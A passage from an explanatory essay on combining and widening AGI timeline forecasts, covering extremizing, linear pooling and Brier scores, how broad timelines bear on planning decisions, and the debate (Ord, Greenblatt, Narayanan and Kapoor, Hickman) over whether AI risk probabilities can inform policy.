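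Shared evidence makes the case for extremizing much weaker. If all four people moved to 70% after reading the same report, the right answer is 70%. If there were two reports and two people read each, it is 84%. In that second case, an analyst who wrongly treated four cautious forecasts of 60% as independent would get almost exactly the right answer by accident. AGI forecasters rely on many of the same benchmarks and read each other's work, so their situation is closer to sharing one report than to each having a different one. But their evidence still differs somewhat, since an employee of an AI company may have seen unreleased models and an economist may know more about how slowly firms adopt new technology.

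The example also assumes that all four people judged their evidence correctly. If the events they call 70% happen 60% of the time, they should say 60%, and the group's forecast should be 84%. When people are overconfident, their pooled forecast may even need to move toward 50%. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) examines when this correction, known as anti-extremizing, is appropriate.

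The effect of caution on a pooled forecast depends on the reason for it. A forecaster who lowers her probability to 60% because her own record shows that she overstates her evidence improves the pooled forecast. If she lowers it because other people might know something she doesn't, she makes the pooled forecast worse, since the pool already includes what they know.

### Pooling probabilities of catastrophe, and dates

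Extremizing also needs a starting point. *Skew-Adjusted Extremized-Mean* explains that forecasts should move away from the prior probability, which isn't always toward the nearer end of the scale. Suppose four people each give a 10% probability of catastrophe, based on independent evidence. If they all started at 50%, each has found evidence against a catastrophe, and together their evidence supports a probability of about 0.015%. If they all started at 1%, each has found evidence that multiplies the odds by 11, and the combined probability is more than 99%.

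Neither number is fit for use, because people who estimate this risk mostly share the same arguments. But the two numbers show that you can't pool forecasts well without knowing where each forecaster began. Widening toward an unstated reference value makes those starting points harder to work out.

When forecasters disagree, averaging their forecasts also has a guaranteed benefit. Suppose two people say 20% and 60%. If the event happens, their Brier scores (lower is better) are 0.64 and 0.16, which average 0.40, while their pooled forecast of 40% scores 0.36. If it doesn't happen, their scores average 0.20 and the pool scores 0.16. The pool does better by 0.04 either way, and this benefit depends only on how far apart the two forecasts are. Krüger (2024), in *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool*, proves that the same holds for a large family of scores,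 including some that grade whole distributions. If both people first halve their log-odds, their forecasts become 33% and 55%, and the benefit of pooling falls to 0.012. This is a real loss if they disagreed because they knew different things, but not if they disagreed because they were overconfident.

Krüger also extends the underconfidence result from probabilities to distributions such as date forecasts. An average of calibrated distributions is too wide, and it gets wider the more they disagree. The invented forecaster's 90% interval runs from 16 months to 12 years, and her colleague's from 5 years to 45. Averaging their curves gives an interval from about 20 months to 35 years, nearly 40% wider than either of theirs on the logarithmic scale. If both had first stretched their forecasts by a factor of 2.44, the combined interval would run from 5 months to 140 years.

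The person combining them could average the ends of the intervals instead. On the logarithmic scale, this gives a median of 7.7 years and an interval from 2.6 to 23 years, no wider than the originals. Krüger finds that this method can be better calibrated than averaging the curves, though it isn't perfectly calibrated either. If the two forecasters are overconfident, however, averaging their curves may add about as much width as their forecasts need. Combining the forecasts of Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil, as Toby Ord suggests, therefore already widens them somewhat, and a reader who does so should think carefully before widening them further.

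### Do differences over AGI carry information?

Blurring the differences between people's AGI forecasts matters only if those differences come from what each person knows, and not mainly from temperament or which friends they talk to.

AI Digest's survey of forecasts for 2025 allows a partial test, because respondents also said when they expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Epoch AI compared people who expected such machines by 2030 with people who expected them later. The first group tended to predict higher benchmark scores but wasn't more accurate overall. On the five benchmark questions, its average accuracy score was −0.014, against +0.059 for the other group, where higher is better. A difference at least that large would occur by chance about 39% of the time. Individual accuracy scores ranged from around −6 to 2, so knowing which group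 a forecaster belonged to would barely help predict her score.

This evidence therefore gives readers no reason to put more weight on one camp's dates. But the survey can't rule out a real disagreement between the camps. Epoch AI points out that two people can expect the same benchmark results and still disagree about AGI, because one of them thinks benchmarks are a poor guide to AGI. This is a central difference between Eli Lifland, whose median was around 2031 at the time, and Ege Erdil, who has argued that AGI is decades away. A year of benchmark scores can't settle their disagreement, since both might have predicted the scores correctly.

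Differences between other groups have been more informative. Todd found, for example, that superforecasters had underestimated recent AI progress, while company leaders had mostly been too optimistic. A reader who had seen only heavily widened forecasts from both groups would have had trouble noticing this.

Forecasters could preserve this information by widening only the part of the forecast they doubt. Lifland and Erdil could each publish a fairly narrow prediction for benchmarks and a separate, wider one for how long AGI will take once AI reaches a given benchmark score. Readers would see that the two forecasters agree about benchmarks but disagree about the time from there to AGI, and could look for evidence about that. If each published only a very wide range of dates for AGI, the two forecasts would overlap almost completely and readers wouldn't know what to investigate.

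### Publishing a view before deferring to others

A forecaster can also lose information by agreeing too readily. Suppose the invented forecaster and her colleague read each other's work and each moves halfway, on the logarithmic scale, toward the other's median. Both now publish 7.7 years. That may be each one's best estimate, but a newcomer who reads both will think that two experts reached it independently. He may then become very confident in it, and his forecast will look like a third piece of evidence to the next reader. The particle physicists' method of widening an error bar when measurements disagree would also fail here, because the published medians are now the same.

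In a comment on *Broad Timelines*, which Ord posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in March 2026, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt said he tries to avoid such "deference cascades" by usually stating probabilities closer to what he would believe before deferring to anyone. He gave perhaps a 25% chance that AI would fully automate AI research and development within two and a half years, and 50% within five. After deferring, his distribution is a bit wider, with a later median. Deferring also raises his probability for very early dates, since some people he respects expect AGI even sooner than he does.

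This policy makes sense when readers will combine Greenblatt's numbers with other people's, but it is less helpful to those who want to know what he would bet on. His published figures lie somewhere between the two views, so a reader can't recover either one exactly. He thinks the difference is small in his case. When it is large, the forecaster should publish both numbers, as Geoffrey Hinton did for the risk from AI. Readers can then use the forecaster's own impression if they are pooling forecasts, or the adjusted figure if they trust her judgement of her colleagues.

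Even a forecaster who wants to report her own view may not be able to identify it. Greenblatt says he can't fully separate his views from deference, because he formed them by talking to many different people. Two forecasters who publish "independent" dates may have talked to the same researcher, so a reader who pools their forecasts should still assume that the forecasts rest on a good deal of shared evidence.

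## Can a very wide forecast still guide decisions?

Toby Ord's 80% interval for transformative AI runs from 3 to 100 years. One objection to such a wide range is that nobody can plan with it. If AI could transform the world in a few years or not for a century, any plan, including doing nothing, seems as reasonable as any other.

Planners can still use a very wide forecast, because they usually need only the probability that AGI will arrive before a particular plan delivers its benefits. Consider a training programme that takes five years to produce specialists and is worthless if AGI arrives sooner. The invented forecaster, whose median is 4 years, originally gives it a 37% chance of success. That chance rises to 45% if she stretches her forecast by a factor of 2.44, or to 46% if she instead mixes in a vague, later forecast. Either change moves the late end of her 90% interval from 12 years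 to more than 50, but raises the programme's chance of success by less than ten percentage points.

An emergency plan that helps only if AGI arrives within a year is more sensitive to how the forecast is widened. It has a 2% chance of being useful under the original forecast, 20% after stretching and 2% with the mixture.

### When widening changes the best plan

Suppose a plan costs *C* whatever happens and brings a benefit *B* if AGI arrives when the plan assumes. If the probability of that is *p*, the expected gain is *pB* − *C*, so the plan is worth carrying out when

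*p* > *C*/*B*.

Widening a forecast changes the decision only if it moves *p* across this threshold. The training programme is worthwhile on all three versions of the forecast if success returns three times its cost, which puts the threshold at 33%, and on none of them if success returns only twice its cost, which puts it at 50%. The choice of version changes the decision only when the return is between about 2.2 and 2.7 times the cost.

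The two forecasts lead to different decisions about the emergency plan over a much larger range of returns. The plan has to return about 50 times its cost to be worthwhile under the original forecast, but only five times under the stretched one.

The table adds a project that pays off only if AGI is more than 25 years away, and uses an invented return for each plan. The last three columns show the expected benefit per dollar spent, so a plan is worthwhile wherever that figure is above $1.

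| Plan | Return per $1 if it succeeds | Original | Stretched | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency plan (AGI within 1 year) | $20 | $0.40 | $4.00 | $0.40 |
| Training programme (AGI after 5 years) | $3 | $1.10 | $1.30 | $1.40 |
| Long project (AGI after 25 years) | $20 | $0.06 | $2.60 | $1.80 |

If the forecaster can choose only one of these plans, the best choice is the training programme under her original forecast, the emergency plan under the stretched forecast, and the long project under the mixture. With other returns, the same plan might be best under all three forecasts. Widening matters most for plans that depend on very early or very late dates, and for those plans the method of widening matters too.

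The disagreement about the emergency plan would not last long. If a year passes without AGI, the chance that it arrives in the following year is 13% on the original forecast, 17% on the stretched one and 11% on the mixture, all well above the plan's 5% threshold. Her choice today is therefore whether to start preparing for an emergency now or in a year.

### Preparing for more than one date

In *Broad Timelines*, Ord uses Kokotajlo's January 2026 forecast to show the risk of planning for a single date. In that forecast, AI had only a 35% chance of reaching the level of top experts during the next US presidential term, even though that was the most likely term. Someone who prepared only for that term would have had a 65% chance of preparing for the wrong one.

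The terms differ in more than who is president. If transformative AI arrives in 2028, Ord expects the leading companies and technologies to be much the same as today. By 2035, the current leaders might have gone bankrupt, China might have overtaken the US in making chips, and unemployment caused by AI might have made strict regulation popular. He therefore advises people who take late dates seriously to rely less on plans tailored to today's politics and to avoid statements that will discredit them if nothing dramatic happens for ten years.

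Ord worries that a government minister who hears "we don't know" will take it as permission to assume whichever date is convenient. He compares the minister to the mayor of a town near a volcano. Some experts think the volcano could erupt within a year, and others think it will take ten years or more. The mayor can't just believe the second group. He needs an evacuation plan in case the volcano erupts soon, and he should also start building earthworks to divert the lava, even though they would take too long to help in an early eruption. He can't wait for the experts to agree either, because they may not agree until the eruption has begun.

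The world is least prepared for an early arrival, so Ord thinks society should put more effort into preparing for early dates than their probability alone would justify. He thinks governments do far too little of this. People who already work on AI risk may do so much that they are betting on an early date rather than hedging against one.

Ord defends slow projects using the example of a book, which he thinks takes about five years to plan, write, publish and have an effect. He sees about a 1 in 5 chance that transformative AI will arrive within five years, so the book keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have had. Switching to a quicker project makes sense only if that project is worth at least 80% as much as the book would have been without this risk. Ord guesses that when a person's best option before considering AI would take five to ten years to pay off, it is still the best about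 half the time after taking AI into account.

His own career gives him some encouragement. He nearly didn't write *The Precipice*, his 2020 book on existential risk, because he thought AGI might be too close. Giving What We Can, the charity pledge organisation he co-founded in 2009, now has more than 10,000 members. He chose these examples knowing how they had turned out, so they show how much a slow project can achieve but not how often slow projects succeed.

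The argument also depends on his dates. The hypothetical forecaster's book would keep 37% of its value, so it would have to be 2.7 times as valuable as an immediate alternative to be worth choosing. In November, Lifland and colleagues gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Someone who put that chance at 50% would expect a five-year project to lose at least half its value, and probably much more, because such AI could also arrive in the following years.

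Ord does not think each person has to prepare for every date. An official who can influence policy this year should do so, while someone with a rare chance to build an institution over ten years should take it. The group can then cover all the plausible dates, as long as its members don't all prepare for the same one.

### Should most specialists work on short timelines?

Ryan Greenblatt agrees with Ord that forecasts should be broad, but thinks most people working on AI risk should still focus on the possibility that advanced AI arrives early. In that case, fewer people will have had time to prepare, and the world will have changed less, so it is easier to see what would help. He also thinks an early arrival would be more dangerous, which makes work on it more valuable.

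His other main reason is that work aimed at early dates usually remains useful if AGI comes late, while work aimed at late dates is less often useful if AGI comes early. For example, a method for monitoring AI systems that is ready in 2027 may still help in 2035, but a research field that matures in 2035 can't help in 2027. One commenter doubted that preparing for early dates does so little harm if AGI comes late. AI companies have argued that AGI is coming soon and that they should therefore be at the forefront to make it safe, and the commenter thinks this has led them to speed up its development.

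Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) distinguishes the probability that AGI arrives on a given date from leverage, which is how much good a given effort would do if AGI arrived then. To compare two dates, we multiply each date's probability by its leverage.

Greenblatt gives about a 50% chance that AI will fully automate AI research within five years. On his forecast, earlier and later arrival are equally likely, so even a small advantage in leverage is enough to favour work aimed at the earlier period. Ord gives transformative AI about a 20% chance within five years, so work aimed at the earlier period would need at least four times the leverage to be favoured. The comparison is rough because they are forecasting different milestones. Widening a forecast can therefore change which period people should work on, but a disagreement about leverage can easily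 matter more.

The Effective Altruism Forum version of *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage* gives a reason to prioritise scenarios in which AGI arrives late. In those scenarios, AI will probably also improve more slowly after AGI, which would give institutions more warning and time to respond. The future would then be better by default, so preventing an AI takeover would be more valuable.

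Some campaigners think people already know enough to act. One advocate of a pause in AI development argues that catastrophe has been too likely and too close for at least two years, and that a good plan shouldn't change with every new forecast. The advocate has also seen people drop projects that would have been most effective around 2029 in favor of quicker but worse ones, as if work that continued past the median forecast date had no value.

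This amounts to saying that every credible forecast already puts *p* above the threshold *C*/*B*, so widening can't affect the decision. That may be right for a particular policy, but people who think a pause would be very costly will set a higher threshold. Lifland and colleagues tie the case for a pause more closely to the date. They say that if a superhuman AI researcher is coming in 2027, it is extremely urgent to pause or slow development of the most advanced AI, because they don't think companies are on track to make one safe by then.

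The forecast matters for slow projects. An advocate of research into raising human intelligence reports that several funders declined because they expected AGI too soon. If the research needs 20 years, it has a 10% chance of finishing before AGI if AGI is 90% likely within that period, and a 60% chance if AGI is 40% likely. A funder who is 90% sure AGI will arrive by then, but knows she tends to be overconfident, could be rejecting a project that is several times as valuable as she thinks.

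### Are extinction probabilities fit for policy?

The probabilities discussed so far have been about dates. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that governments should not base decisions on any estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction.

They think there are only three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic. An insurer can point to past accidents involving similar drivers, but nothing similar to extinction by AI has happened. An astronomer can combine a physical model with records of thousands of small asteroid impacts to estimate how often large ones occur, but nobody has a comparable model of AI. That leaves personal judgement, which is persuasive only if the forecaster has a good record on similar questions.

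In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, AI experts and superforecasters spent months discussing risks to humanity's survival. The experts' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction before 2100 was 3%, and the superforecasters' was 0.38%. Few participants changed their minds, although the organisers offered money for persuading others.

A gap that large can decide a policy. Suppose a precaution costs $100 billion and would cut the risk by a tenth, and a government values avoiding extinction at $100 trillion. The benefit *B* is a tenth of $100 trillion, or $10 trillion, so the threshold is 1%. The government should take the precaution if it believes the experts and reject it if it believes the superforecasters. If a cautious superforecaster halves the log-odds of her 0.38% forecast without learning anything new about AI, she gets 5.8% and now supports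 the precaution.

If the government values avoiding extinction ten times as much, the threshold falls to 0.1%, and both medians are above it. Narayanan and Kapoor worry that this reasoning can justify drastic measures against even a tiny risk, because some people consider extinction almost infinitely bad on the grounds that it would prevent all future lives.

They also argue that you can't tell from a track record whether someone exaggerates small risks. They imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event and another who also knows it but never gives a forecast below 1%. They calculate that, with the log score, it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the first would score better.

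That figure assumes that the two forecasters answer different questions, so most of the difference in their scores comes from luck. If they answer the same questions, roughly 100,000 are enough. If every question is about an event with a true probability below 1%, about a thousand are enough. A higher floor is easier to detect, as Friedman and colleagues found when they rounded superforecasters' most extreme forecasts. Still, nobody has a thousand resolved questions that resemble human extinction, so Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion holds for that risk.

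Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, replies that policymakers will form an opinion about the risk anyway, and that numbers make opinions clearer. Hickman, a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, points out that Narayanan and Kapoor themselves describe a risk as possibly "negligible", a word that readers will interpret in different ways. She also sees value in tracking how a forecast changes. In mid-December 2021, Metaculus forecasters gave a 34% chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023. That rose to 45% in late January and 70% on February 11, thirteen days before the invasion, while news articles still contradicted each other.

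The Ukraine forecast doesn't answer the main objection, since Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasters have a good record in geopolitics. But another of Hickman's examples supports her case in a way she may not have intended. She imagines a sceptic who puts the risk of extinction at one in a million and the chance of a major AI-enabled cyberattack at 1%. If the attack happened, he would raise his extinction estimate to one in a thousand. These numbers are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of moving to one in a thousand already implies a risk of at least one in 100,000, ten times what he claims. Nobody could have pointed out the inconsistency if he had only said "negligible" and "unlikely".

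Narayanan and Kapoor make a forecast of their own when they write that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk. A commenter on their essay asked how they could be confident of this if the risk is so hard to estimate, and whether policies should also have to help if the risk turns out to be high.

*AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in 2025, responds to uncertainty by recommending policies that don't require a probability. These policies would help whatever happens with AI, and include early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers, and more technical expertise in government. The paper also argues that a liberal state shouldn't restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

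People can support such measures without agreeing on a forecast. The *AI 2027* team expects AI to radically transform the world within a decade, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect gradual change. The two groups still wrote an article together for Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

But some choices can't satisfy everyone. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that releasing powerful models openly would spread power and strengthen defences if AI develops gradually, but would make a superintelligence harder to control. They recommend cautiously promoting open models for now, while staying ready to change course. That makes sense only if they consider an uncontrollable superintelligence unlikely enough in the near future, so their recommendation still depends on a probability, which they don't state.

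Since then they have put more emphasis on gathering evidence. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* warns policymakers against "the false comfort of prediction" and advises them to get better at reacting to surprises. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a research organisation that will regularly test whether AI can do open-ended AI research, partly to give early warning of rapid self-improvement. In their first tests, expert reviewers rejected the papers that AI agents produced.

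Their announcement appeared on November 10, the same day Lifland and colleagues predicted a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. A planner who is unsure which group to believe could decide in advance what she will do if the agents' papers start to pass review. She would still have to forecast how much time she would then have left to act.

### How people understand a year or a range

A planner can use a wide forecast only if she receives the full range, and the press coverage of *AI 2027* suggests that she often won't. Millions of people read the scenario, including US Vice President J. D. Vance, according to Rodriguez and Cox. *AI 2027* mentioned its authors' uncertainty several times, but AI Futures Project complains that newspapers still implied they had been confident about 2027. When the group later published a new model, the *Daily Mirror* reported: "AI expert reveals exactly how long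 is left until terrifying end of humanity".

The year in the title was partly an accident. Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2027 when the group began its first draft in January 2024, and he moved it to 2028 two months before publication. A co-author later explained that changing the dates in a nearly finished draft would have taken a lot of work. Scenarios also tend to give early dates because they describe events going roughly to plan. A builder who adds up the steps of a job may get four months but still promise to finish in six, because something usually goes wrong.

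Some readers thought *AI 2027* should have had a later year in its title, so that critics couldn't dismiss it if nothing dramatic happened in 2027. Others thought it was right to warn people about an early date even if that date was less than 50% likely. Another suggestion was to call it "AI 2027–2047", which would at least have made the uncertainty obvious. The November update again has a single year in its subtitle, *Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All*, although by the authors' own estimates AI that can do all white-collar work might well not arrive that year.

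A published range might have caused different misunderstandings. Yaniv and Foster found that people may prefer a narrow range that misses the true value to a very wide one that contains it. When a reader of Ord's essay told friends that AGI "could well be between 2030 and 2040", he found that most people thought this uselessly vague.

People can also interpret the same probability differently. Narayanan and Kapoor mention that Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because she put the chance of AI doom at only 15%. They would use that term only for someone whose estimate was about a thousand times lower.

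Ord suggested telling people instead that leading forecasters consider AGI possible by 2030 and likely by 2040. This gives people two dates and a reason to prepare for both. Another commenter proposed publishing the dates by which AGI is 25%, 50% and 75% likely. American universities describe their applicants' test scores in much the same way, and families seem able to use those figures.

The invented forecaster originally put those dates at about two and a half, four and six years away. After stretching her forecast, she puts them at 16 months, 4 years and 12 years. The outer two are the ends of her original 90% interval, because she stretched it by the amount that suits someone whose 90% intervals are right half the time. If she published only "16 months to 12 years", readers couldn't tell whether she was 90% or 50% sure of that range, so she should always publish the probability with it.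 For a planner with a specific project, she could also give the chance that AGI will arrive before the project is finished.
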